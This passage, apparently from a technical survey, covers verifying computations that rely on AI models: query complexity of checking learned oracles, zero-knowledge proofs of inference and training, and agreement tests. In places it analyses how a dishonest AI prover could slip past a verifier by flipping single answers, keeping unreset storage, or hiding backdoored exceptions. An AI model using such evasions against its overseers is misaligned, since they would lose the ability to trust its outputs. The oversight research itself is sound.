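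The verifier can also test whether the oracle is close to a low-degree polynomial. Aaronson and Wigderson cite a procedure of Babai, Fortnow and Lund that always returns the correct value if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. If the oracle is far from every such polynomial, the procedure reports failure often enough that repeating it will reveal this. This is an advantage over the robust case, where the verifier gets no warning if the computation isn't robust.

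However, an oracle can be extremely close to P over the whole field and still disagree with P on every ordinary question. With 100-bit questions and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, only 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹²⁸⁰⁰ possible query points consist entirely of 0s and 1s. If the oracle disagreed with P on all of these, self-correction would replace all of its ordinary answers with P's values, and the protocol would verify a computation that consults P instead of the oracle. The verifier could compare the oracle and P on a sample of ordinary questions, but it would probably miss a single disagreement among 1,000 questions, as it missed the flipped answer in the parity example.

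## Which learnable classes allow exact verification

Low-degree polynomials help the verifier because two different ones over a large field never differ in just one place. Other classes of functions may have a similar property. The papers that followed up on Chen and colleagues in October and November 2026 don't address the case where the oracle belongs to a publicly known class and the verifier wants to confirm a computation's exact output with few queries, even when a single oracle answer can change that output. Goldwasser and Kalai, and Chiesa and colleagues, rely on robustness or signatures instead.

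*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier restore the prover, an AI model, to a saved earlier state and question it again. This makes proofs for robust computations more efficient. In the paper's experiment, the oracle is a trained classifier of handwritten digits, and the verifier makes about 76 queries to check computations with up to 67 million oracle calls. The guarantee still comes from the computation's robustness and doesn't use any property of the oracle.

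Much of the question still has an elementary answer. Results below without a named source are derived here from the definitions and are not published theorems.

### A learnable class that defeats the verifier

Suppose everyone knows that the lawyer objects to at most one of the contract's 2,000 passages. The oracle returns 1 for a passage the lawyer objects to and 0 for any other. The class then has 2,001 members: the zero function, for no objections, and 2,000 functions that each equal 1 at only one passage, a different one for each function.

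This class is among the easiest to learn. Its VC dimension is 1, because no function in it equals 1 on more than one passage. A learner that has seen no objection can guess that there are none and be wrong about at most one passage in 2,000.

Now the prover claims that the lawyer objects to nothing. The flipped-answer argument still applies because the class contains every function with a single objection. With an error of at most 1/3 on each side, the verifier has to ask at least 667 questions. If it must accept every true claim and accept false ones at most 1% of the time, it has to ask 1,980. An arbitrary oracle would require no more, so the promise that the oracle is learnable doesn't reduce the number of questions.

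*On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) studies the mirror image of this class, in which every function outputs yes everywhere or everywhere except at one point. It proves that removing a single function makes classes as hard as this one easy. Here that function is the zero function. If the lawyer is certain to object to exactly one passage, the prover names it and one query confirms it. The VC dimension is still 1, but the number of queries drops from 667 to one. Removing one function lowers the VC dimension by at most one, so the VC dimension cannot predict how many queries verification takes.

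### Compare a description with the oracle

A large distance between the members of the class is enough to rule out this kind of cheating. If the prover holds a description of the oracle, the protocol is short:

1. The prover sends a description h of a function in the class, or a commitment to h if the description is long.
2. The prover proves that h belongs to the class and that the computation outputs 1 when h answers the queries in place of the oracle.
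3. The verifier picks random inputs, obtains the value of h at each, and asks the oracle about the same inputs.
4. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and all the answers agree.

Step 2 involves no oracle. Since h is an explicit function, the computation that uses it is ordinary, and the classical protocols apply.

Suppose the claim is false. The computation outputs 1 with h and 0 with the oracle, so h and the oracle are different functions. Both belong to the class, so if the class has distance δ, they disagree on at least a fraction δ of inputs. One random query misses the disagreement with probability at most 1 − δ, and k independent queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵏ, which is less than e^(−δk). So ln(1/β)/δ queries are enough to keep the chance of error at most β.

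This number doesn't depend on how long the computation is or how sensitive it is to any single answer. The prover can't falsify just a few answers, because every other function in the class differs from the oracle in many places.

The prover must fix h before it learns which inputs the verifier will use. If the verifier reads the whole description of h, even a prover with unlimited computing power can't change it later. With a hash-tree commitment, the verifier doesn't have to read the whole description, but the proof becomes an argument, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Rewinding could also hold the prover to h, without cryptography. The verifier would save the prover's state once h is fixed and put each question to a fresh copy, so no answer could depend on the other questions. Guan and colleagues warn that this fails if the prover can use storage that the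 verifier doesn't reset.

The low-degree protocol of Chen and colleagues has a similar structure, but its prover commits only to the oracle's values along one curve. The protocol therefore doesn't need a description of the whole oracle, which could have 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients for a polynomial in 100 variables.

### Cubic rules with 1,000 features

Suppose an oracle answers yes or no to applications, each with 1,000 yes-or-no features. Its rule is a polynomial over the field with two elements, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, so multiplication is AND and addition is XOR. Lee, Servedio and Wan point out in *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case* that every yes-or-no function of such features has exactly one polynomial of this form. The class in this example contains the polynomials of degree at most 3, so each term combines at most three features.

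Such a polynomial has 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 + 166,167,000 = 166,667,501 coefficients, each 0 or 1. Each oracle answer is one bit, so learning an arbitrary rule in the class takes at least that many queries. That many are also enough, because the answers for all applications with at most three features present determine the coefficients.

Checking a description takes far fewer queries, because the class has distance 1/8. The sum of two different cubic polynomials is another nonzero polynomial of degree at most 3, and it equals 1 exactly where the two disagree. Suppose one of its terms of highest degree is x₁x₂x₃. Fix the other 997 features in any way. No other term can cancel x₁x₂x₃, since that would take a term of degree above 3. What remains is a nonzero polynomial in three variables, and it equals 1 for at least one of their eight combinations. The same holds for every way of fixing the other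 features, so the two rules disagree on at least one application in eight. (A highest term with fewer features gives an even larger share.)

A wrong description therefore passes 104 random queries with probability at most (7/8)¹⁰⁴, just under one in a million. The prover sends about 21 megabytes, and the oracle answers 104 queries instead of 167 million. Each query is a yes-or-no question about a combination of features, so nobody has to evaluate the rule at points of a large field.

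The number of queries needed rises quickly with the degree. For degree d the distance is 2⁻ᵈ, so the same confidence takes about 14,000 queries at degree 10 and 14.5 million at degree 20. The description becomes impractical at lower degrees. At degree 5 it has about 8.3 trillion coefficients, which fill a terabyte.

The prover's help matters most when the class is large. Suppose a class has M members and distance δ, and the verifier has unlimited computing time but no prover. After k random queries, the chance that some wrong member still fits all the answers is at most M(1 − δ)ᵏ. So ln(M/β)/δ random queries are enough to identify the oracle, and a prover saves ln(M)/δ of them. For cubic polynomials that saving is very large. But suppose the rule depends on only three of the 1,000 features. There are at most 43 billion such rules, and 287 random queries identify the right one, compared with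 104 to check a description. The prover spares the verifier a search through 43 billion candidates, but it reduces the number of queries by less than a factor of three.

### Questions chosen to fit the description

If the prover states that a deadline rule has t = 30, the verifier can check this by asking about 30 days and 31 days. If the answers are yes and no, t must be 30. Random queries are a poor way to check these rules, since t = 30 and t = 31 differ on a single deadline.

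These two questions form a specifying set for the rule t = 30, meaning no other rule in the class gives the same answers to both. Goldman and Kearns define the teaching dimension of a class as the size of the smallest specifying set for the member that needs the most questions. The deadline rules have teaching dimension 2. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible deadlines, finding t by halving the range would take 100 queries, while checking it would still take two.

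Goldman and Kearns assume a helpful teacher who picks examples for a learner. The learner may choose any function in the class that fits the examples, so the teacher has to rule out all but one. This requirement also makes the method safe when the teacher is an untrusted prover. If the oracle's answers match h on a specifying set for h, then h is the oracle's function, whoever supplied h. The check cannot err, and the verifier needs no randomness. Goldman and Kearns also describe a model by Jackson and Tomkins that treats the teacher and learner much like a prover and a verifier. Even in that model, the teacher has to rule out every other function in the class.

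The verifier must know that its questions form a specifying set. For many classes, there is a method for constructing one, but Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest such set is, in general, equivalent to the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Each question covers the functions it rules out, and the task is to cover all the wrong functions with as few questions as possible.

The teaching dimension is never larger than the number of queries that exact learning takes, because any queries that let a learner identify a function with certainty form a specifying set. It can be much smaller, as it is for conjunctions, which are rules that accept an application if certain features are present and certain others are absent. A conjunction that fixes all of 100 features accepts exactly one application out of 2¹⁰⁰, and a learner without help may have to try nearly all the applications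 to find it. Goldman and Kearns prove that n + 1 queries are always enough to specify a conjunction on n features, so 101 are enough here.

They give an example with five features, where the rule requires feature 1 to be absent and features 2 and 5 to be present. The verifier first asks about 01001 and 01111. If both answers are yes, features 3 and 4 don't matter, since each takes both values, and any condition on the other three features must match the values they have in both strings. The verifier then changes those three features in 01001 one at a time, and asks about 11001, 00001 and 01000. If all three answers are no, all three conditions are necessary.

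This works only because the always-no function is not one of these conjunctions. If the class also contained it, a prover could claim that the oracle rejects everything. With 100 features, the verifier would then have to rule out 2¹⁰⁰ conjunctions that each accept exactly one application. This is the same problem as with the lawyer's one objection, and it would take about 4 × 10²⁹ queries.

Specifying sets don't reduce the number of queries needed for cubic polynomials. Goldman and Kearns show that if the XOR of any two functions in a class also belongs to the class, the teaching dimension is at most about log₂ M, where M is the number of functions in the class. For cubic rules with 1,000 features, that limit is 166,667,501, which is also the number of queries it takes to learn the rule. The verifier can't do better without randomness, because each answer gives one linear equation for the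 coefficients, and with fewer equations than coefficients, more than one rule fits the answers. With random queries and a one-in-a-million chance of error, the verifier needs only 104.

### How many queries any protocol needs

Random comparison and specifying sets are special cases of a more general method. Suppose the prover has sent h, and call a function g in the class a rival if the prover's claim would be false for g. The verifier draws a question from a probability distribution, which may depend on h, and detects g if g and h differ on that question. Let r be the highest detection probability that the verifier can guarantee against every rival. If it draws k questions independently, it accepts a false claim with probability at most (1 − r)ᵏ, so ln(1/β)/r queries are enough to keep this probability at or below β.

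No single-prover protocol with unsigned answers can do much better. Choosing a question and a rival is a two-player game. By the minimax theorem, there is also a way to pick the rival at random so that no question exposes it with probability above r. Suppose the oracle is a rival picked this way, and a cheating prover that holds h behaves as an honest prover would if the oracle were h. A verifier that asks v questions exposes the rival with probability at most vr, so it accepts a false claim with probability at least 2/3 − vr. Keeping this error to at most 1/3 requires at least 1/(3r) questions. Drawing questions from the best distribution achieves the same error with about 1.1/r questions, a little over three times the lower bound.

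For the lawyer with at most one objection, r is 1/2,000. For deadline rules it is at least 1/2, since the verifier can choose between the two questions by tossing a coin. For cubic polynomials it is at least 1/8. If a robust computation's queries don't depend on earlier answers, a rival has to differ from h on more than a fraction ε of them, so asking one at random gives r of at least ε. The verifier needs a large r, which can come from the computation, the class or both.

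The formula counts only oracle queries. The verifier may be unable to find the best distribution in reasonable time, and the prover may be unable to find h. The formula is also for the worst oracle in a class, so it doesn't settle the open problem of Barbara and colleagues, which concerns typical oracles.

The oracle doesn't have to be learnable either. Suppose someone encodes a database of a million arbitrary bits with an error-correcting code in which any two encoded databases differ in at least 10% of their positions, and the oracle returns the bit at any position of the encoded database. Then 132 random queries are enough to check a description of the oracle, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong one. But learning the oracle takes at least a million queries, because the database can be any million bits and each query returns only one bit.

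### Sorting the classes

The table gives the distance of several classes on n yes-or-no features, and the number of random or chosen queries needed for the hardest member of each. The random queries reduce the chance of error to one in a million, while the chosen queries leave no chance of error because they form a specifying set.

| Class | Distance | Random queries | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
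| Parities (XOR of some of the features) | 1/2 | 20 | n |
| Polynomials of degree at most d over two elements | 2⁻ᵈ | at most 13.8 × 2ᵈ, rounded up | the number of coefficients |
| Juntas (rules that depend on at most k features) | 2⁻ᵏ | at most 13.8 × 2ᵏ, rounded up | between about 2ᵏ log n and k2ᵏ log n |
| Decision trees of depth at most k | 2⁻ᵏ | at most 13.8 × 2ᵏ, rounded up | at most the number of coefficients for degree k |
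| Conjunctions, without the always-no function | 2⁻ⁿ | on the order of 2ⁿ | n + 1 |
| Conjunctions with the always-no function, halfspaces, decision trees of depth n, general neural networks | 2⁻ⁿ | on the order of 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ |

Juntas and shallow decision trees allow exact verification because they can be written as low-degree polynomials. A decision tree tests one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree of depth k, the product of the conditions on the path to each yes leaf has degree at most k. Every application reaches exactly one leaf, so the sum of these products is the tree's answer. A junta on k features is a tree that tests all k. Because their polynomials have degree at most k, two different trees or juntas of this kind disagree on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of applications, however many features there are in total.

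The figures for chosen queries on juntas come from Lee and colleagues and leave out constant factors. They grow with n, unlike the figures for random queries. To show that a junta always answers no, the verifier must query every combination of values on every set of k features.

A halfspace is a rule that assigns a weight to each feature and accepts an application if the weights of the features present add up to at least some threshold. For any single application, there is a halfspace that accepts only that application. It gives weight 1 to the features the application has and weight −1 to those it lacks, and its threshold is the number of features the application has. Any other application lacks a feature with positive weight or has one with negative weight, so its total falls below the threshold. The rule that rejects every application is also a halfspace, with a threshold that no application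 can reach. So for 100 features, a verifier again needs about 4 × 10²⁹ queries to confirm that the oracle rejects every application.

A single artificial neuron with a step output computes a halfspace, so any class of neural networks that includes these neurons has the same problem. A decision tree with only n + 1 leaves can also single out one application by testing all n features in a row, so a tree's depth matters more than its size. The random comparison also fails for a polynomial with only one term if that term multiplies all n features.

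Such exceptions can occur even when the oracle is monotone, meaning that an extra favourable feature never turns a yes into a no, as could plausibly be true of a lawyer's judgement. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that even monotone formulas of modest size have exponential teaching dimension.

Lee and colleagues give an example that shows why. Suppose a contract has 1,000 possible safeguards in ten groups of 100, and the lawyer accepts it if at least one group is complete. The lawyer rejects any contract that lacks exactly one safeguard in each group. But for each such contract, another monotone rule accepts it and agrees with the lawyer on every other contract. This rule accepts everything the lawyer accepts, plus any contract that contains the 990 safeguards in the rejected one. Adding any safeguard to those 990 completes a group, so the lawyer already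 accepts every other contract that contains them. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, contracts that lack exactly one safeguard in each group, and a specifying set has to include them all. Choosing queries at random doesn't help much, because the verifier would still need a third as many for an error of 1/3.

### Easy members of hard classes

These are worst cases, and most members of a hard class may be easy to check. Lee and colleagues prove that monotone rules with at most s alternatives on n features have specifying sets of at most s(n + 5) questions on average. For 11 alternatives and 1,000 features, this bound is 11,055 questions, compared with 10²⁰ for the lawyer's rule above. They also cite Anthony and colleagues' result that halfspaces need on the order of n² questions on average.

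According to Lozin, Razgon and colleagues (2017), in *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points*, every halfspace on n features needs at least n + 1 questions, and nested functions need exactly n + 1. For the nested function x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃), the four questions 110, 101, 100 and 011 are enough. Suppose the oracle answers yes, yes, no and no. Changing 100 to 110 turns a no into a yes, so feature 2 has a positive weight. Feature 3 does too, because changing 100 to 101 has the same effect. Then 111 scores higher than 110, so the oracle must accept it. The remaining inputs, 000, 010 and 001, score lower than 011, so the oracle must reject them.

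When only some members of a class are easy to verify, the verifier can refuse any description whose specifying set is too large and check the others in full. A false description still can't pass, because the specifying set for the described function rules out every other function in the class, including the hard ones. However, an honest prover fails whenever the true oracle is a hard member.

How often this happens is difficult to predict from the averages, because they count every function in a class equally, and a lawyer's rule isn't picked at random from all possible formulas. The claims that matter most in safety checks also tend to be hard to verify. "The lawyer objects to nothing" and "the model never approves a dangerous request" both mean that there are no exceptions, and such claims need the most queries in a class that allows single exceptions.

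### What the guarantee assumes

The oracle has to belong to the class exactly. Suppose the lawyer follows a cubic rule except on one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of features. A prover that sends the cubic rule will pass 104 random queries almost surely, but if the computation queries the oracle on the exception, the verifier may accept a false result. More random queries would not realistically find the exception. Checks on average behaviour, such as those in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026), tolerate small departures from a claimed average but can't reveal one rare exception, which someone may have planted as a backdoor.

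The prover also has to have an exact description of the function. Learning an arbitrary cubic rule with 1,000 features from a person who answers one question every ten seconds without a break would take about 53 years. The method is therefore more realistic when the oracle's owner can give the prover a description, or when the class has few coefficients.

A large distance makes this requirement easier to meet in one respect. If a learner outputs a member of the class that disagrees with the oracle on less than a fraction δ of inputs, that member must be the oracle itself. For cubic rules, a learner that outputs a cubic polynomial with an error rate below 12.5% has found the exact rule. This doesn't hold for a neural network trained to imitate the rule, because the network is generally not a cubic polynomial and can be right on 99% of inputs while still being a different function.

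Finally, the oracle has to answer wherever the verifier samples. The distance of 1/8 is a share of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of features, most of which describe contracts that nobody would write, with contradictory clauses. A lawyer may have no settled opinion about them. If the verifier can ask only about the contract's 2,000 real passages, the distance has to hold on those passages alone. But with 167 million coefficients, some cubic rule will generally differ from the lawyer's on one passage and agree on the other 1,999. The verifier then needs at least 667 queries, as it did for the lawyer with at most one objection.

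## Proofs about a model whose weights are known

A neural network is hard to check from its answers alone, because another network may differ from it on only one input. This difficulty does not arise when the verifier has the weights or a commitment to them, since the weights determine every answer. If a trained model M reviews the contract, M's arithmetic can replace the circuit's oracle gates. Kilian's protocol and its successors then apply, and the verifier makes no oracle queries.

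The flipped-answer attack fails because a prover that changes one of M's answers would have to prove that the changed answer follows from the committed weights. The computation doesn't have to be robust, and M doesn't have to be a low-degree polynomial or belong to a class with a large distance. The verifier also doesn't need a second prover or an oracle's values at field points.

This is enough when the model's answer is correct by definition, for example when a developer has decided to score drafts with a fixed reward model or a regulator requires a particular filter to approve every output.

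### From weights to integers

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, while language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and round after every step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the model with an integer version that has an exact rule for every rounding. The field used in *Sable* has p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 elements, or about 2.1 billion.

Arithmetic modulo p must give the same results as ordinary arithmetic. Modulo 11, for example, 3 × 4 equals 1, so a prover could pass off 1 as the product of 3 and 4. Sable prevents this by limiting the size of every number. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most about 2¹⁴, so a sum of 2¹⁵ such products is at most about 2²⁹, well below p.

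The model has to scale large sums back down before the next layer can use them. To prove that 1,000 divided by 256 rounds to 4, a prover can write 1,000 + 128 = 4 × 256 + 104 and show that the remainder, 104, lies between 0 and 255, since no other integer in place of 4 gives a remainder in that range.

### Checking a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of matrix products, in which a table of weights W multiplies a table of activations X (the numbers that one layer passes to the next). The sum-check protocol suits these products well. Take a small case modulo 11, where W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and X has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their product Y has rows (4, 7) and (7, 6). If 0 and 1 number the rows and columns, the extensions with degree at most 1 in each variable are

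W(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k − 3ik,

X(k, j) = 2 − k − j + 3kj,

Y(i, j) = 4 + 3i + 3j − 4ij.

The rule for multiplying matrices is Y(i, j) = W(i, 0)X(0, j) + W(i, 1)X(1, j). It holds for all field elements i and j, because both sides have degree at most 1 in each variable and agree on the 0s and 1s. The check runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random point, say i = 2 and j = 3, and computes Y(2, 3) = −5, which is 6 modulo 11.
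2. The prover sends the polynomial s(k) = W(2, k)X(k, 3), which is 6 + k + 4k² modulo 11.
3. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 6. Here s(0) is 6 and s(1) is 11, or 0.
4. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes s(4) = 8. It accepts if W(2, 4) times X(4, 3) is also 8. These values are 7 and 9, and 63 is 8 modulo 11.

Suppose the prover claims that the top left entry of Y is 5. The value at (2, 3) then becomes 8, so the prover has to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. This polynomial agrees with the true one for at most two of the 11 values of k.

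In a network, the prover opens W(2, 4) from the commitment to the weights. X(4, 3) becomes a new claim about the output of the previous layer, and the check moves backward layer by layer until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier knows. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, steps 2 to 4 take 12 rounds instead of one. For a product of n × n matrices, the prover's extra work grows with n², while the work of the multiplication itself grows with n³.

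### Looking up the rest

Exponentials and other non-linear functions would have a very high degree as polynomials. The prover instead uses a public table that lists each permitted input with its output, and shows that every pair in its calculation occurs there. Suppose field elements f₁, …, f_N encode the prover's pairs and t₁, t₂, … encode the table's rows. The prover states how often it used each row, mⱼ times for row j, and the verifier tests at a random α whether

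Σ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

A pair that isn't in the table leaves a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, unless the pair occurs exactly p times, because p equal terms add up to 0 modulo p. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups for 4,096 tokens (word fragments), far more than p, so a false pair could occur that often. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into 103 groups, each smaller than p, and gives each group its own counts.

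Sable commits to the weights with a hash tree over an encoded form of them, and anyone with a copy of an open model can recompute the tree's root. The prover replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of the messages so far, so the argument is a single file that anyone can check later.

### The systems of 2025 and 2026

*DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, would need 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for a reply of 2,000 tokens. These totals include a 986-second commitment and an 803-second proof for every token. But the prover must commit to the model only once, and one proof can cover a whole reply. Each token a language model produces depends only on the tokens before it, so once the reply is finished, one pass over the prompt and the reply reproduces every choice of token.

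*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole replies from two small models, GPT-2 at 174 tokens per minute and Gemma 3 at 86, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Sable does the same for a model with 32.5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which handles a model with about 400 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 17 billion. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the first token after the prompt.

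The table gives Solberg's figures for Sable and for FlashProve's proving time. FlashProve's other figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and zkLLM's figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). All proving times are for one GPU.

| System | Model | Length | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
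|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | 223 s for 24 prompts | 18.8 MB per prompt | 17–21 s per prompt |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |

Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM was on its largest model, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. zkLLM's proofs are far shorter because it uses a different kind of commitment. They also hide the weights, which Sable's do not.

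### What 10,000 calls would cost

Sable can prove four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds, at 4.4 cents per sequence. A computation that calls the model 10,000 times, with up to 4,096 tokens per call, would need 2,500 proofs. On one GPU that takes 7.3 days and costs about $440, and on 100 GPUs it takes less than two hours. The proofs can be split across GPUs even when later calls depend on earlier answers, because the prover can first run the whole computation and then prove all the recorded calls in parallel. The verifier can rerun the surrounding computation with the recorded answers to confirm that it makes these calls.

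The proofs would fill about 580 GiB, and checking them would take 18.6 hours on one processor core. FlashProve may suit the contract better, since a yes-or-no answer can be a single token. For 10,000 prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, it would take about 26 hours on one GPU and produce 188 GB of proofs. The 2,000 passages alone would take about five hours.

These costs are low compared with a lawyer's fees, but less so compared with rerunning the model. Solberg's software for the integer model processes four sequences in 5.6 seconds on a GPU, while checking their proof takes a processor core 26.8 seconds. The verifier performs far fewer operations than the model, and a better program might check a proof in a few seconds. Even so, someone who has the weights and a suitable GPU could run the model again. Proofs are worth using when the weights are secret, when the verifier has no such hardware,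 or when many people want to check the same result.

The prover could go further and prove that the verifier accepts all 2,500 proofs, then send only that proof. Solberg, who has built the hashing part, estimates that the first layer would add about 10% to the proving time.

### The model that runs and the model in the proof

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scores slightly lower than the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (81.8% versus 83.2%), and the two agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. A proof about the integer version therefore doesn't establish what the original would have answered. For a learned oracle, the simplest solution is to make the integer version the oracle from the start and measure its accuracy separately.

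In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) objects that providers won't serve such a version. Their systems use floating-point numbers, where (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The order of additions can change with the hardware and with the other requests in the same batch, so two runs of the same prompt by an honest provider may choose different tokens and then produce different replies. Song instead keeps the original model, records its intermediate results, and proves that a random sample of them lies within the permitted rounding error.

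By default this takes 315 samples and allows just under half of the computation in every reply to be wrong. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving. Such a check can catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model. It isn't enough for the contract, where a prover might need to falsify only a few steps to turn one "no" into a "yes". The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also accepts a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. It samples paths through the network and takes milliseconds, while zkLLM takes minutes. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) studies interactive proofs for approximate arithmetic.

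The program that checks the proofs can also differ from the protocol on paper. Anthropic's team proved FlashProve's protocol sound in Lean, but according to Pogorelec, this doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. A slower verifier written in Lean gave the same result as the fast one on every test proof.

### Secret weights

A company may want to prove its model's answers without publishing the weights. Each Sable proof reveals some values that depend on the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely. Two computations with 10,000 separately proved calls each would exceed that number. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so they reveal only that the claim is true. Its commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and can be used for roughly 16 million requests.

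If the weights are secret, the verifier knows that one fixed model gave all the answers but not what kind of model it is. A prover that chooses the weights after writing the contract could commit to a model that approves everything. The prover therefore has to commit to the weights before writing the contract, and someone has to connect that commitment to a model that people have reason to trust.

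One way is to test the committed model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. Because the questions come after the commitment, the trainer can't tune the model to them. The estimated proving time for a model with 13 billion parameters is 131 seconds, the sum of separate measurements of the main operations. Liang and colleagues have not timed a complete run.

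### Proofs of training

Another way is to prove where the weights came from. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines a proof of training, in which the prover shows that it knows a dataset matching a commitment and that a stated training procedure turns this dataset into the committed model. If the dataset consists of a lawyer's signed judgements, such a proof rules out a model that the prover secretly trained on other labels. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) lists other deviations that its protocol would catch, such as skipped or reordered updates and altered training settings.

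Training is much harder to prove than inference. Each step runs the model forward, works backward to find how each weight affected the error, and updates the weights. A large model needs many such steps. According to Liang and colleagues, the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove each step for VGG-11, a small image classifier. VeriLoRA needs about 250 seconds per step for models with 13 billion parameters, but it covers only a form of fine-tuning that changes a small set of added weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days.

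In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to avoid most of this work (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*). The trainer would commit to intermediate results during training, independent devices would record traffic between the machines, and an auditor would demand proofs for randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the GPUs would have to give exactly repeatable results. They expect a proof of concept to take about three years, and nobody has built the system yet.

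A proof of training is only as good as the dataset and procedure it refers to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider forges the dataset or chooses it freely. The auditor should also fix the trainer's random choices in advance. Otherwise, the trainer can train many models on the same honest data and keep the one that approves its contract.

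### A correct proof of a wrong answer

A proof that M approved passage 1,374 is valid even if M was wrong to approve it. A proof of training doesn't rule out such an error, since a model trained honestly on accurate labels can still misjudge a new passage.

Self-proving models, which Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced in 2024, prove that an answer is right. The prover is the learned part. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and gives the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 as proof. The verifier checks the equation and confirms that 18 divides both numbers. Every common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 18. If the model had answered 6, a proof of inference could still show that 6 was its answer, but no such equation exists for 6.

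As Chen and colleagues explain, the verifier in this scheme has the usual protection against false answers, while the model only has to prove its answers on average over some distribution of questions. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or know how the model learned. But the method only works for questions that already have an interactive proof, such as computing a greatest common divisor. There is no such proof for whether the lawyer would accept passage 1,374, and M's weights don't supply one.

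## Checking a trained model against what it stands for

Since M's weights don't determine what the lawyer would say, the verifier has to ask the lawyer at least some questions. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) points out that even a flawless proof of training doesn't change this. The important quantities are how often M agrees with the target T (the lawyer, or another human judge) and how much disagreement the computation can tolerate.

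### How much agreement is enough

If a computation is ε-robust with respect to T, and M disagrees with T on at most a fraction ε of the questions that come up when the computation runs on M, then the computation gives the same output with M as with T.

If no question depends on an earlier answer, this follows directly. In the complaint count, both runs use the same 10,000 questions. With ε = 0.01, M's answers differ from the human reader's in at most 100 places, and the output stays the same under any 100 changes. If questions depend on earlier answers, the two runs may contain quite different questions. But Chen and colleagues count changes level by level, so questions that differ because of an earlier mistake don't count as further changes. The only changes counted in M's list are then the places where M disagrees with T in M's own run. M's list is therefore ε-close to the true one and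 leads to the same output. Nobody has to carry out the run with T, which would take 10,000 human answers.

The computation must be robust with respect to T, but most of T's answers are unknown. For a count, the verifier can use the margin in M's list instead. If M finds 4,700 complaints about late delivery and at most 100 of its answers are wrong, the true number is at most 4,800, so there is no majority. If M finds 4,950, the result is too close to call. This shortcut doesn't work with adaptive queries, because T's run may include questions that M's run never reached.

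### A test that allows for honest mistakes

Chen and colleagues' protocol rejects after a single mismatch. If M disagrees with T on 0.5% of the questions, a run with 200 checks therefore rejects an honest prover about 63% of the time, even when the output is right.

A threshold test avoids this. The verifier checks k random positions and accepts if the number of mismatches is at most some limit, and the rest of the protocol stays the same. If the claim is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list are wrong, so the verifier can expect more than εk mismatches. If the prover is honest and M disagrees with T at a rate a below ε, the verifier can expect ak. With the limit halfway between these two numbers, a standard tail bound (Chernoff's) shows that

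k = 8ε ln(1/β)/(ε − a)²

checks keep the probability of each kind of error at or below β.

A direct calculation gives smaller numbers. For ε = 1% and less than a 1% chance of each error, 1,200 checks are enough if a is 0.1%, with up to 4 mismatches allowed. If a is 0.5%, the verifier needs about 7,000 checks and can allow 50 mismatches. If a is 0.9%, it needs about 205,000 checks. Checking 7,000 of the 10,000 complaints saves little human work, but for a computation with a million questions, 7,000 checks save more than 99% of it. So M's disagreement rate has to be well below ε.

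The test compares the list with T directly, so the verifier doesn't need a proof that M produced the list. The test would work equally well on answers from a different model or a person.

### Testing the model once

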